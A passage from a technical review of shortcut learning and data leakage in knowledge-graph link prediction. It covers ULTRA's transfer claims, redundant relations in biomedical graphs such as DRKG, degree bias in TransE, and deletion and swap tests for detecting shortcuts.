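ULTRA also did well on the rebuilt datasets. On the two FB15k-237 test graphs with new relations, Shomer and colleagues found that it reached a Hits@10 of 69.6% and 64.5%, compared with 27.5% and 33.3% for the best models trained on the matching training graph. Because ULTRA's usual pretraining data could have contained some of the test triples, they had retrained it without the source graph. Retraining lowered its score by at most 4.7 points across seven test graphs, so memorised answers account for little of the lead.

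### A baseline that counts

*A Simple Baseline for Inductive Knowledge Base Completion* (Meilicke, Gemulla and colleagues, KR 2026) argues that scores like ULTRA's are still not good evidence of transfer. The cutting procedure makes some answers far more common than they were in the source graph. If the entity "screenwriter" isn't in the test graph, every triple that points to it disappears, and the remaining professions take up a larger share. The table shows this for the profession relation in FB15k-237 and its four inductive versions. The last row gives the MRR of a method that ignores the person and ranks professions by how common they are in the test graph.

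| | Full dataset | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common profession | actor | singer-songwriter | musician | actor | film producer |
| Its share of profession triples | 20.7% | 38.4% | 35.0% | 66.2% | 36.9% |
| MRR of ranking by popularity | 0.432 | 0.583 | 0.482 | 0.848 | 0.669 |

Their baseline extends this idea to four kinds of rule, all of them counted from the input graph. It doesn't use the training graph at all. The examples come from v3:

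- *An answer is common for the relation.* Everyone is an actor, with a confidence of 66.2%.
- *The query entity has some edge of another kind.* Anyone with a film to their name is a film director (33.3%).
- *The query entity has one particular neighbour.* Anyone who won a certain award for visual effects worked on a film as a makeup artist (26.3%).
- *Another edge already joins the two entities.* If one person lists another as a friend, the friendship is mutual (66.6%).

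A rule's confidence is the share of its predictions that are true in the input graph. The baseline scores each candidate answer by the highest confidence of any rule that predicts it. For a person credited with a film, these rules give actor 66.2% and film director 33.3%, so the baseline ranks actor first. If the person is a director, the right answer ranks second and still contributes a reciprocal rank of 0.5 to the MRR.

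The fourth kind of rule is the same lookup that beat the embedding models on FB15k, so the baseline measures more than frequency. But the baseline uses only the query entity's own edges, so it can't follow a path from a person through an employer to a city. Computing all its rules and predictions took less than six minutes per dataset on an office laptop.

Meilicke and colleagues compared the baseline with published results on 27 datasets. The table averages their MRR figures by source graph.

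| Source graph | New in the test graph | Datasets | Baseline | ULTRA, zero-shot | ULTRA, fine-tuned | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | entities | 4 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.640 |
| FB15k-237 | entities | 4 | 0.487 | 0.497 | 0.508 | 0.477 |
| NELL-995 | entities | 4 | 0.637 | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.464 |
| ILPC | entities | 2 | 0.286 | 0.296 | 0.306 | 0.100 |
| FB15k-237 | entities and relations | 4 | 0.362 | 0.395 | 0.390 | 0.166 |
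| Wikidata | entities and relations | 4 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.252 | 0.152 |
| NELL-995 | entities and relations | 5 | 0.366 | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.291 |
| All | | 27 | 0.429 | 0.435 | 0.443 | 0.342 |

Zero-shot ULTRA beats the baseline on 17 of the 27 datasets, but its average lead is less than 0.01. The baseline beats the best earlier model on 23 datasets, all except the four from WN18RR. The baseline counts in the test graph without any training, and its lead over those earlier models is nearly as large as the one that had seemed to come from ULTRA's pretraining.

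Meilicke and colleagues claim only that these results are insufficient evidence that ULTRA transfers relational knowledge, not that it fails to do so. They also don't recommend the baseline as a method. They think the simplest explanation is that ULTRA and the baseline both draw on the skewed frequencies, but they list this as a possibility and did not test it.

ULTRA and the baseline can have similar averages while giving quite different answers. The baseline leads ULTRA by 0.084 on NELL-995 v2 and trails it by 0.068 on one of the NELL-995 datasets with new relations. ULTRA may combine several pieces of evidence where the baseline uses only its best rule, and it may also learn that one fact rules out another, as NBFNet did in Betz and colleagues' zoo. Testing whether ULTRA depends on the frequencies would require changing them in the input graph and checking whether its rankings change accordingly.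 Meilicke and colleagues document the skew in detail for only one relation, so its contribution elsewhere is uncertain.

### When half of the answer is already there

*Half a Link can Be Enough to Predict a Whole Link* (Gregucci, Theeb and colleagues, June 2026) is an audit that comes closer to separating these explanations. It divides each test triple into two half-links. For the query (France, comprises, ?) with the answer Eiffel Tower, the query half is the query itself and the answer half is (?, comprises, Eiffel Tower). The query half is *seen* if the input graph lists anything else that France comprises. The answer half is seen if the graph lists anything else that comprises the Eiffel Tower.

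If the correct answer is a seen entity, the model has some evidence that this entity has already been an answer for the relation. Ranking by popularity depends on this, because a profession that nobody in the input graph holds would get a count of zero.

Gregucci and colleagues sorted the test triples of the 57 benchmarks used for ULTRA into four scenarios. They tested ULTRA and two successors, MOTIF and TRIX, on the 51 benchmarks that were not pretraining graphs and had triples in all four. MOTIF extends ULTRA's relation graph with patterns that involve three or more relations. TRIX records which entities connect each pair of relations, and alternates between updating its entity and relation vectors. The table gives the average share of test triples in each scenario and the zero-shot MRR.

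| Query half | Answer half | Share | ULTRA | MOTIF | TRIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seen | seen | 40.9% | 0.392 | 0.379 | 0.388 |
| unseen | seen | 26.5% | 0.547 | 0.529 | 0.561 |
| seen | unseen | 25.5% | 0.133 | 0.164 | 0.184 |
| unseen | unseen | 7.1% | 0.245 | 0.267 | 0.268 |
| All test triples | | 100% | 0.358 | 0.359 | 0.378 |

ULTRA and MOTIF have nearly the same overall score, 0.358 and 0.359, because ULTRA is ahead when the answer half is seen and MOTIF is ahead when it is unseen. MOTIF leads by 0.267 to 0.245 when both halves are unseen, and by 0.164 to 0.133 when only the answer half is unseen. A researcher who wanted a model for answers that are new to a relation would choose MOTIF, but would have no reason to prefer it based on the overall score alone.

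MOTIF's lead over ULTRA with both halves unseen holds in all three families of benchmarks, but in some it is small and rests on few queries. One Wikidata benchmark on health has only about 20 such queries. The lead disappeared when Gregucci and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the benchmarks with new entities and relations. ULTRA's MRR rose from 0.214 to 0.250, while MOTIF's rose only from 0.229 to 0.235.

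The mix of scenarios varies between benchmarks. Both halves are seen for 98% of the test triples in Hetionet and for none in NELL-995. Gregucci and colleagues attribute this variation to how people split the data. Because the mix varies, a model's average score can change with the choice of benchmarks even if its ability in each scenario stays the same.

To check whether answers with a seen half are simply well-connected entities, Gregucci and colleagues compared answers with similar numbers of edges. Among answers with 34 to 55 edges, ULTRA's MRR was 0.511 when only the answer half was seen and 0.133 when only the query half was, so the number of edges can't account for the gap.

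They attribute the low score for a seen query half to distraction, meaning that the known answers for what France comprises compete with the missing one. In DBpedia100k, ULTRA scored at least one known answer as high as the missing one in 66% of such cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a query has several known answers, one of them will often outscore the missing answer by chance, and filtered ranking removes known answers anyway. Distraction would lower the MRR only if false candidates that resemble the known answers also rose.

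### What pretraining adds

Gregucci and colleagues also trained a version of ULTRA in which the two GNNs kept their random starting weights and only the final scoring layer, about 10% of the parameters, was trained. Comparing it with the fully trained model shows where pretraining helps. They report averages for two of the scenarios, and the averages for the other two can be calculated from their scores for each benchmark.

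| Query half | Answer half | GNNs left random | Fully trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seen | seen | 0.30 | 0.39 | +0.09 |
| unseen | seen | 0.42 | 0.55 | +0.13 |
| seen | unseen | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| unseen | unseen | 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

Pretraining the GNNs helps only when the right answer has already been an answer for the same relation. This supports Meilicke and colleagues' suspicion more directly than the tie with their baseline does. If ULTRA had learned general rules, such as that people live where their employer is based, pretraining should also help at least a little with cities where nobody in the input graph lives yet.

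The table is also evidence of transfer, because weights learned on three graphs improve predictions on dozens of others. The weights may carry over a better way of judging which of a relation's usual answers suits a particular query. That takes more than counting common answers, since on full graphs such as YAGO3-10 and Hetionet a model has to choose among many of them. But the experiment used one set of random weights, and another set might change the small differences in the last two rows.

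### A fault in the model or in the claim?

Gregucci and colleagues correctly state that a seen half-link is not leakage, since the input graph never contains the test triple. An inverse triple in FB15k contains the missing fact, whereas knowing that some people in a graph are actors doesn't determine whether Marie is one. These regularities are also available in practice, because someone who runs ULTRA on a company's graph gives it the whole graph, including the frequencies. A model that ignored them would perform worse.

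The central claim of *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* is that one pretrained model, ULTRA, scores higher than models trained separately for each dataset, and nothing in the later papers overturns that. Reading the target graph is also part of the inductive task, as Meilicke and colleagues acknowledge when they defend their own baseline for doing so. But the scores can't support the further inference that ULTRA has learned relational rules on one graph and applies them on another, though the word "reasoning" in the title implies it.

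A model's reliance on shortcuts is a fault only where it makes the model fail. ULTRA's MRR is 0.133 when the input graph already pairs the relation with the query entity but not with the answer. This is a weakness because it would affect anyone looking for answers that a relation has never had. Fine-tuning on a separate training graph partly fixes it, raising ULTRA's score in that scenario from 0.103 to 0.149 on the benchmarks with new entities and relations. The input graph therefore contained useful evidence that the pretrained model had failed to use.

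The strength of these cues depends on how the benchmarks were cut. PPR's Hits@10 on FB15k-237 rises from 2.7% to 42.7% after the cutting, which removes most of the graph's professions. Real graphs don't have to lose entities this way before they are queried. Meilicke and colleagues propose dropping the requirement that the two graphs share no entities. A new product usually joins an existing category, and a new protein may interact with known ones, so the requirement makes the test less like the problem that motivated it.

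## Biomedical graphs: redundant relation types and well-connected nodes

Biomedical knowledge graphs usually combine several databases with overlapping contents. When a trial shows that a drug works against a disease, curators at one database may record the result as "treats", curators at another may record it under a code, and a text-mining program may extract it again from the published abstract. If the graph's builder copies all three records with their labels, the graph holds one fact as three edges. A human reader can tell from the labels where each edge came from, but a link predictor treats each label as a separate relation.

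The Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph (DRKG) has redundant relation types. Researchers built it to search for COVID-19 treatments, merging six databases with data from recent papers. It has 97,238 entities, 5,874,261 triples and 107 relation types. A compound that treats a disease can be linked to it by a "Treats" edge from DrugBank, a "T" edge from GNBR (a graph that software extracted from text) and a "CtD" edge from Hetionet.

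Drug repurposing means finding a new disease that an existing drug can treat. The three treatment relations are real counterparts of the invented "treats" and "approved_for". A model can copy one from another, but the graph contains none of them for a use that nobody has discovered.

### Giving each meaning one name

*VitaGraph* deals with the problem by refactoring DRKG's relation types so that relations with the same meaning share a name. The table shows part of the mapping.

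| New relation | Old relations |
|---|---|
| TREATMENT | Treats (DrugBank), T (GNBR), CtD (Hetionet) |
| CMP_BIND (a compound binds to a gene's product) | Target (DrugBank), B (GNBR), CbG (Hetionet), Binder (DGIdb), three relations from IntAct, one from COVID-19 preprints |
| GENE_BIND (two genes' products bind) | B (GNBR), GiG (Hetionet), Binding (STRING), three relations from IntAct, one from COVID-19 preprints |
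| ACTIVATOR | A+ (GNBR), Activator and Agonist (DGIdb) |
| BLOCKER | A− (GNBR), Antagonist, Blocker and Channel Blocker (DGIdb) |
| DOWNREGULATION | E− and N (GNBR), CdG (Hetionet), Inhibitor (DGIdb) |

GNBR's "B" appears twice because GNBR used the letter for two kinds of binding, which DRKG already stored as separate relations.

Merging relation names exposes duplicates only if each entity also has one name. Suppose two databases record the same drug binding to the same target, but one lists the drug by its DrugBank number and the other by its PubChem number. The two edges remain different triples until both the relation names and the drug identifiers match. VitaGraph resolved 2,508 redundant compound identifiers and 118 redundant disease identifiers, then deleted 842,262 duplicate triples, about 14% of DRKG.

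To measure the leak in the original graph, they divided its target triples at random into 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test, repeated this ten times, and ran three checks on each split:

- *Identical or reversed triples.* Does the training set contain the test triple itself, or the same triple with head and tail swapped?
- *Relations that mean the same.* Does a test triple match a training triple once both have the new relation names?
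- *Duplicated entities.* Does a test triple match a training triple once each drug, gene or disease has a single identifier? If a drug is in the graph twice, its two nodes have similar neighbours and similar vectors, so an edge hidden from one node may still be visible on the other.

For protein–protein interactions, 65.5% of test triples overlapped with the training set. For the task that VitaGraph calls drug repurposing, the figure was 18.7%. This task predicts edges between compounds and genes, so the figure measures leaks about what a drug acts on, not about which diseases it treats. Side-effect prediction had no overlap, because all of DRKG's side-effect edges came from a single database. The validation set overlapped with the training set by almost the same amount as the test set did, so validation could not have revealed the problem.

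The next table gives AUC for three GNNs before and after the cleaning.

| Task | Test triples that overlap | R-GCN | R-GAT | CompGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein–protein | 65.5% | 0.885 → 0.893 | 0.904 → 0.875 | 0.924 → 0.859 |
| Compound–gene | 18.7% | 0.914 → 0.928 | 0.876 → 0.858 | 0.904 → 0.827 |
| Compound–side effect | none | 0.881 → 0.899 | 0.811 → 0.840 | 0.870 → 0.865 |

*VitaGraph* attributes most of the performance on DRKG to redundancy and leakage, but these scores don't support a claim that strong. Averaged over the three models, AUC fell by just under 0.03 on each of the two leaking tasks and rose by about 0.01 on side effects. The directions of these changes are consistent with a leak, most clearly for CompGCN. But if copied answers had produced most of the protein–protein score, removing them should have lowered it by far more than 0.03.

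The two graphs also differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the leak. Besides merging relations, the developers removed 17,553 non-human genes, replaced the data on biological pathways and added 339,867 side-effect edges from another source. The final version adds biological features for genes and chemical features for compounds, which raises the average AUC on compound–gene edges to 0.916, above DRKG's 0.898. Comparing only the first and last versions would therefore show no drop in AUC from removing the duplicates.

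MRR is too noisy to show the effect of cleaning. On compound–gene edges, R-GAT's MRR rose from 0.133 to 0.239 after cleaning, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 0.267. The published Hits@1 means and standard deviations are consistent with scores that move in steps of 0.25, which would happen if each run ranked only about four queries.

### What a merger can lose

Two relations can overlap heavily and still differ in ways that matter to a pharmacologist. VitaGraph's DOWNREGULATION combines DGIdb's "Inhibitor", for a drug that blocks a protein's activity, with Hetionet's "CdG", for a drug that lowers a gene's expression (how much of its product the cell makes). Statins, for example, block an enzyme that makes cholesterol, and liver cells respond by producing more of that enzyme. With separate relations, a graph can record that a statin inhibits the enzyme and raises its expression.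 After the merger, these facts become a DOWNREGULATION edge and an UPREGULATION edge between the same drug and gene, which seem contradictory.

The binding relations lose detail too. IntAct distinguishes a direct interaction from an association, which may only mean that two molecules belong to the same complex. A pipeline that deletes reversed duplicates can also lose direction. If protein A binds protein B, then B binds A, so one edge is enough. But two genes can each regulate the other, and those are separate facts. *VitaGraph* describes removing reversed duplicates without exempting such relations.

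Merging relation types doesn't remove every leak either. An inhibitor usually has to bind to its target, so a CMP_BIND edge in training can still reveal a DOWNREGULATION edge in the test set. Merging those two types would remove this leak but lose another real distinction. VitaGraph's mapping keeps some related meanings separate, such as treating a disease and relieving its symptoms.

*KGATE* automates the alternative, which is to keep the relation names and delete from training any triple that repeats a test triple under another relation name. The model then keeps the distinction between inhibition and lowered expression wherever that distinction doesn't reveal an answer.

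### Three kinds of leakage, measured separately

Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage*, took this second approach. They tested seven embedding models and three GNNs on Hetionet, BioKG and ShepherdKG, a graph of over five million triples for diagnosing rare diseases. They also went beyond redundancy, dividing leakage into three kinds:

- redundancy between the training and test sets;
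- illegitimate features, meaning cues that a model should not use, for which they tested node degree (the number of edges a node has);
- test sets that don't resemble the cases in which people will use the model.

For the first kind, they searched for overlapping relations using Akrami and colleagues' 80% thresholds, but found none in ShepherdKG. The redundancy they measured there came from a routine data preparation step. ShepherdKG has three undirected relations, which link drugs to drugs, diseases to diseases and proteins to proteins. Many embedding models expect directed relations, so researchers often add a reversed copy of each such edge under a new name, such as "drug_drug_rev". A random split then leaves the copies of many held-out edges in the training set. The table gives MRR over all relations, with this leak and with those copies deleted from training.

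| Model | Copies left in training | Copies deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| ANALOGY | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| HolE | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| TransE | 0.23 | 0.22 |

On disease–disease edges alone, ComplEx and ANALOGY reached MRRs of up to 0.6 with the copies and fell below 0.1 without them. The other two embedding models, DistMult and TransD, had low overall scores with or without the copies.

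The GNNs' overall MRR changed by at most 0.006. The scoring function may partly explain this, because all three GNNs used RESCAL, which lost only 0.03 on its own. The result therefore doesn't show that GNNs in general are robust to this leak. One GNN, which averages the messages from a node's neighbours, did worse on the redundant relations when the copies were present (0.17 with them, 0.24 without). Brière and colleagues suspect that about 214,000 extra drug–drug edges diluted the useful messages.

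Redundancy also made no consistent difference to predicting which drugs treat which diseases, the relation that matters for repurposing. ShepherdKG contained no duplicate of that relation. The result might differ in DRKG, where three databases each contribute a treatment relation.

### Shuffled treatments

To test whether models relied on degree, Brière and colleagues shuffled the treatment edges, which randomized the drug–disease pairs but kept the number of edges for each drug and disease. A model that used only degree should do about as well on the shuffled graph as on the original. On ShepherdKG, RESCAL's MRR for treatments fell from 0.27 to 0.02, and ComplEx and ANALOGY fell from about 0.2 to 0.02. These models had therefore learned something from the particular drug–disease pairs.

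The GNN results were less reassuring. On ShepherdKG, the GNNs predicted treatments too poorly for the shuffle to be informative, with MRRs below 0.07 before and after. On BioKG, the best GNN scored 0.54 on the original graph and 0.50 on the shuffled one. The researchers shuffled the edges before splitting them, so the test pairs were random too, and a score of 0.50 on random pairs can't reflect pharmacology. Brière and colleagues found that the GNNs' vectors encoded degree, but they caution that the shuffle may have preserved other structural cues. They report no evidence of predictions driven by degree alone, which is accurate but understates the problem with the BioKG result.

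### Treatments for rare diseases

The largest drops came from changing the test set. Brière and colleagues built an independent test from drug–disease treatment pairs in Orphanet, a database of rare diseases. If a pair was already in one of the three graphs, they deleted it from the graph and kept it in the test. This gave 829 pairs for ShepherdKG. RESCAL, the best embedding model on that graph, had put the right answer in its top ten for 46% of randomly held-out treatments. On the Orphanet pairs, it did so for 3.1%, with an MRR of 0.016. On BioKG, the GNN that had scored 0.54 now scored 0.002. Performance also collapsed on Hetionet, although only 12 pairs were usable there.

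This is partly because rare diseases and their drugs have fewer edges. In ShepherdKG, the median drug in the Orphanet set had 529 training edges of all kinds, compared with 1,196 in the random test set. All models also did better on random test pairs in which the drug or the disease had more than ten known treatment edges.

Brière and colleagues then tried a stricter split, called cold start, in which a test drug has no treatment edges in training. RESCAL's MRR fell from 0.27 to 0.16, and to 0.09 when test diseases had no known treatments. Neither split predicted the Orphanet result, which stayed at or below 0.016 however the researchers divided the training data.

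A shortage of known treatments therefore doesn't fully explain the low Orphanet score, because the cold-start drugs had none and RESCAL's score on them was still ten times its Orphanet score. Diseases in the Orphanet set had fewer edges overall, but the medians were close, at 33 and 41. The graph may lack the biology that connects these drugs to these diseases, in which case the low score reflects missing data and not a shortcut. "Leakage" is also a poor name for this third problem, since the model isn't given any answers. But the problem does show that removing redundant edges from a random split is far from enough to make the score predict performance in use.

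### A benchmark split by date

In *KG-bench*, Wei, Sasi and colleagues (2026) tried to build a benchmark that avoids several of these problems. Their data come from Open Targets, a regularly updated platform that combines more than 20 biomedical datasets. Models train on the 996 drug–disease edges that remained from the June 2021 release after cleaning. For validation and testing, they have to predict edges that curators added later, in the June 2023 and June 2024 releases.

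The graph has only one kind of edge between drugs and diseases, so it has no twin relations there. To remove duplicated entities, Wei and colleagues keep only the parent form of each drug. Sildenafil and sildenafil citrate share an active compound, for example, so they drop the citrate. For diseases, they keep the most specific terms and delete the broader categories above them. Otherwise a model could be trained on the fact that a drug treats a category of disease, then get credit for predicting that the drug treats a disease in that category.

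The best of six GNNs reached an AUC of 0.91 when the test had one false pair for each true pair. With 100 false pairs per true pair, which is closer to real use, the highest F1 score was only 0.28. F1 combines the share of predicted pairs that are true with the share of true pairs the model finds.

Even after this cleaning, the models can still exploit degree, the number of edges a node has. The true test pairs join nodes with an average of about 60 edges, while the randomly chosen false pairs join nodes with about 15, so a model can tell many true pairs from false ones by counting edges. GCN, the simplest of the six models, kept an AUC of 0.83 when Wei and colleagues removed all node features. They attribute this largely to degree, which correlated with GCN's scores at 0.687. Drawing false pairs from equally well-connected nodes would test that explanation.

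Wei and colleagues' shuffling experiment makes it less certain that degree is enough for GCN to predict well. They randomly reassigned training drugs to diseases while preserving every node's number of links, and all six models dropped to AUCs between 0.45 and 0.51, no better than guessing. If degree had been enough, GCN should have stayed well above that. The two findings are compatible only if GCN needs real drug–disease links to learn how to use degree, which they didn't test.

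### Rules that a model ignored

With most link predictors, researchers have to infer from the scores which cues the model used. DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, built one whose reasoning they could read, and found that it used a shortcut. The model predicts a drug's mechanism of action, the chain of molecular events through which the drug produces its effect. For instance, cortisone acetate increases the activity of a receptor protein, which acts on a second protein involved in producing inflammation.

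The MoA-net graph contains 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins and 86 biological processes, such as inflammation. The model predicts which processes a drug induces by walking from the drug along up to four edges, and its path serves as the proposed mechanism. Six rules describe plausible mechanisms. In these, the drug raises or lowers the activity of a protein, which affects the process directly or through one or two other proteins, and the last protein on the path takes part in the process.

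During training, a walk that ends at a wrong process earns nothing. A walk that ends at a right one earns

R = 1 + λ × w

if its path follows a rule with weight w, and 1 if it follows no rule. Every weight starts at 0.5. With λ set to 10, the highest value DeLong and colleagues tried, a correct walk along a rule initially earns 6 points instead of 1.

MARS then adjusts the weights according to which paths succeed. It cuts each successful path into overlapping two-step fragments and compares how often each fragment occurs with how often it would occur if all were equally common. Multiplying these ratios for the fragments in a rule gives a number μ, and the new weight is

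w′ = w × [1 + 2α(μ − 1)/(μ + 1)]

where α sets the size of the change. Suppose a rule has two fragments, one three times as common as expected and the other exactly as common as expected, so that μ is 3. If α is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 rises to 0.55. If μ is below 1, the weight falls.

After the model was trained on the full graph, the rules with consecutive protein–protein steps had consistently low weights. Most successful walks followed no rule. They went from the drug to a process it was known to induce, then to another drug that induces the same process, then to a second process induced by that other drug. This amounts to guessing that drugs that share one effect share others. It may help with approved drugs, but it contains no mechanism and is useless for a new compound with no recorded effects.

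DeLong and colleagues concluded that the model had trouble finding useful paths through the proteins. Interactions between proteins make up 90% of MoA-net's edges, and a protein has about 19 of them on average. Two consecutive steps can therefore follow roughly 350 routes, most of which aren't useful. The detour through other drugs is more reliable, so the model took it and got one point instead of trying for the six points it could rarely reach.

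To check whether degree was responsible, DeLong and colleagues swapped edges at random while keeping each node's degree. The scores hardly changed, probably because more of these detour paths lead to a process that many drugs induce, so a walk through other drugs tends to end at a common process even when the links are meaningless. When they removed the backward edges that the detour requires, MRR fell below 0.1.

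An earlier system, PoLo, had a similar problem that its readable rules obscured. Its most-used rule for predicting treatments on Hetionet was that two drugs with a side effect in common treat the same disease, and its developers took this as evidence that the rules were guiding it. DeLong and colleagues deleted that rule and others like it from PoLo's list. Without those rules, PoLo's MRR was 0.431, compared with the published 0.402. It still used the deleted pattern more than any other, so the rule had described the model's behavior without causing it.

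### Thinning out the proteins

The remedy for MARS was to delete interactions between the best-connected proteins until 10,000 of the 86,786 remained. The table gives MRR on this smaller graph with the backward edges restored, which made the shortcut available again. The last column counts only predictions whose paths follow one of the rules.

| Method | All predictions | Rule-following predictions |
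|---|---|---|
| MINERVA (no rules) | 0.450 | 0.137 |
| PoLo (fixed rule weights) | 0.387 | 0.198 |
| MARS, weights from whole paths | 0.433 | 0.229 |
| MARS, weights from two-step fragments | 0.395 | 0.535 |
| Counting paths that follow the rules | – | 0.508 |

The fragment version of MARS now relied mostly on the rules, but its overall score was lower than MINERVA's. When DeLong and colleagues shuffled the smaller graph, scores dropped sharply, so degree no longer explained the scores on the unshuffled graph. MARS also recovered the correct mechanism for all 33 drug–process pairs in the test set whose mechanism was already known.

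The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Deleting so many interactions left some drugs with no mechanistic path of four steps or fewer to the right process, and the procedure dropped those pairs from the test. This cut the test set from about 320 pairs to about 100, all reachable by a rule-like path. DeLong and colleagues tested the full graph on 100 randomly chosen pairs and found no improvement, but that controls for the size of the test set, not for how the pairs were selected. The last row of the table is another reason for caution, since counting paths along the rules, with a correction for degree and no training, came within 0.03 of MARS.

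Thinning also removes real biological information. Some proteins have many interactions because they do many things, and the graph may lose the path for a drug that acts through one of them. DeLong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest merging similar proteins or adding a penalty for well-connected nodes to the reward.

### Raising a gene's rank with meaningless edges

In *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021) used TransE on Hetionet to rank genes by how likely they were to be associated with a disease, a common first step in choosing what a new drug should act on. They changed the edges of one gene at a time, rather than shuffling thousands of edges together, and retrained the model after each change.

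Before any changes, a gene's score rose with its degree for all 137 diseases in the graph. The same pattern appeared with four other embedding models, and with TransE on two other graphs, DRKG and OpenBioLink. Some well-connected genes outranked genes whose link to the disease was in the training set. On held-out associations, TransE's Hits@10 was 11.8% for genes with more than 1,000 edges and 1.2% for genes with fewer than 200.

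Bonner and colleagues then took TRG, the gene that TransE ranked last for both breast cancer and Fuchs endothelial dystrophy, a rare eye disease. TRG had only one edge in the graph. The researchers added random edges of permitted types, connecting it to other diseases in one version and to genes, compounds and parts of the body in another. These edges were biologically meaningless, but adding enough of them moved TRG to among the genes ranked most likely for both diseases.

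They also removed edges from the top-ranked new candidate gene for melanoma and for fallopian tube cancer. Random deletions lowered the gene's rank, as expected, since they also remove real information. Deleting only its edges to other diseases had little effect, even though those edges seem the most relevant evidence. If they were a small part of the gene's total, removing them would barely have changed its degree, which would explain the result.

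Degree could have this effect because of how TransE is trained, although Bonner and colleagues didn't test this. Their settings created 61 false triples for each true one. If the false triples use randomly chosen entities, each entity appears in well over 2,000 of them during one pass through Hetionet. TRG has only one true edge, so training almost always lowers the scores of triples that contain TRG. A gene with thousands of true edges appears in even more false triples, but training also raises the scores of its thousands of true triples.

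UBC is one such gene. It has nearly 10,000 edges, far more than any other gene in Hetionet, because its product helps cells break down many proteins. Only one of those edges leads to a disease, yet TransE ranked UBC in the top 100 genes for every disease in the graph. It would be a poor drug target, since interfering with it would disrupt processes throughout the cell. In OpenBioLink, where five genes have more edges than UBC, it ranked 3,329th for the eye disease, compared with 23rd in Hetionet.

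By contrast, genes that Hetionet links to melanoma or Parkinson's disease by an expression edge ranked about the same as genes of similar degree without one. These edges record whether a disease raises or lowers a gene's expression, and Bonner and colleagues had expected that a model could easily infer a gene-disease association from either kind.

These results fit with the collapse that Brière and colleagues saw when they shuffled treatments. Degree can raise a gene's score for every disease without being enough to identify which disease a particular drug treats. Some preference for well-connected genes is reasonable, because a gene with many known functions is more likely to have a role in any given disease than one we know almost nothing about. But part of a gene's degree reflects how much researchers have studied it, and a list of genes that are already well studied is of little use to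 a drug company looking for a new target.

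## What deleting, swapping or planting relations can prove

Bonner and colleagues added meaningless edges and showed that TransE's scores depend partly on how many edges a gene has. The same kind of experiment can test whether a model depends on one particular relation. It also revealed the cue that Clever Hans used. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that the horse could not answer when he couldn't see his questioner's face.

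A link predictor can fail on an altered graph for reasons unrelated to the suspected relation, just as a horse that could do sums might still get them wrong if blocking its view made it nervous. The test therefore needs several comparisons.

### The procedure

For a model that reads the graph at test time, the test has five steps:

1. Name the suspected relation, fix the set of test queries and record the model's score on the intact graph.
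2. Delete the relation's edges from the input graph, along with any reversed copies, and score the same queries without retraining.
3. As a control, restore those edges and delete an equal number of other edges at random. Repeat this with several random draws.
4. Compare the two falls in score.
5. Retrain the model without the relation and score the same queries again.

The control edges should touch the same entities as the suspected ones. In a large graph, most random edges are far from any query, so deleting them would barely change the score, and almost any suspected relation would look like a shortcut by comparison. The false-hypernym experiment on WN18RR had a suitable control, a random extra fact with another relation, although it added edges instead of deleting them.

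Swapping is often more informative than deleting. The researcher exchanges the tails of the suspected edges, so that drug A's approval now points to drug B's disease. Every entity keeps its number of edges, so the altered graph is more like the training data than a graph with edges deleted. If the model copies approvals, it should now rank drug B's disease first for drug A. If the change only disrupted the model's predictions in general, that disease would be unlikely to come first.

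Deleting one relation may have no effect if the graph holds the same fact under another name, as DRKG does with its three treatment relations. The researcher has to delete such relations together.

### What a fall in score means

The table gives invented results for three relations, each tested on queries that all have the suspected edge. Scores are MRR.

| | Relation A | Relation B | Relation C |
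|---|---|---|---|
| Intact graph | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Relation deleted | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Control edges deleted | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Retrained without the relation | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| New facts that already have the edge | 2% | 90% | 40% |

Deleting relation C hurts the model's performance, but deleting other edges hurts it just as much. The model learned its weights on a graph with more edges, and it performs worse when some are missing. After retraining without C, it performs almost as well as it did with C.

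The model clearly depends on A and B, because deleting either one lowers the score far more than the control deletion does. Retraining recovers half of the drop, so the rest of the graph contained evidence that the original model had not learned to use. The other half reflects information that only the deleted relation supplied. The scores for A and B are identical, so they can't show whether that information is a copy of the answer or real evidence.

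The last row tells them apart. To fill it in, a researcher takes two dated releases of the database, lists the target facts that appear only in the later one, and counts how many already had the suspected edge in the earlier one. If a is that share, the original model's expected score on new facts is

a × (MRR with the edge) + (1 − a) × (MRR without it)

For relation A, the original model's expected score on new facts is 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.20, or 0.21. That is well below the retrained model's 0.45, so A is a shortcut. For relation B, the original model has an expected score of 0.65 and beats the retrained model, so its use of B is legitimate. The two models have the same expected score when half of the new facts already have the edge.

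This assumes that new facts are otherwise as easy to predict as the test queries, which they may not be. Curators may also add both edges between one release and the next, which would hide which fact they learned first. But without some evidence of this kind, a deletion test can show only that a model depends on a relation.

### Models that store the graph in their weights

Deleting a relation has no effect on an embedding model until the researcher retrains it. *From Latent to Lucid* (Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) explains that training spreads the evidence for a prediction throughout the model's vectors, so nobody can remove it afterwards.

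The researcher then has to choose what to delete before retraining. Deleting the whole relation removes the edges the model could copy, but also the examples from which it learned to copy them, so the new model may learn a different rule. Its score shows how well a model can do without the relation, but not what the original model relied on.

Deleting only the edges that match test facts comes closer to a test-time deletion. TransE would still learn from the remaining pairs that "treats" and "approved_for" have nearly the same vector, but it would have no "approved_for" edge to copy for the test pairs. A large drop in test performance would suggest that the original model had been copying. Akrami and colleagues' comparison of FB15k with FB15k-237 involved a broader deletion, because FB15k-237 leaves out whole relations.

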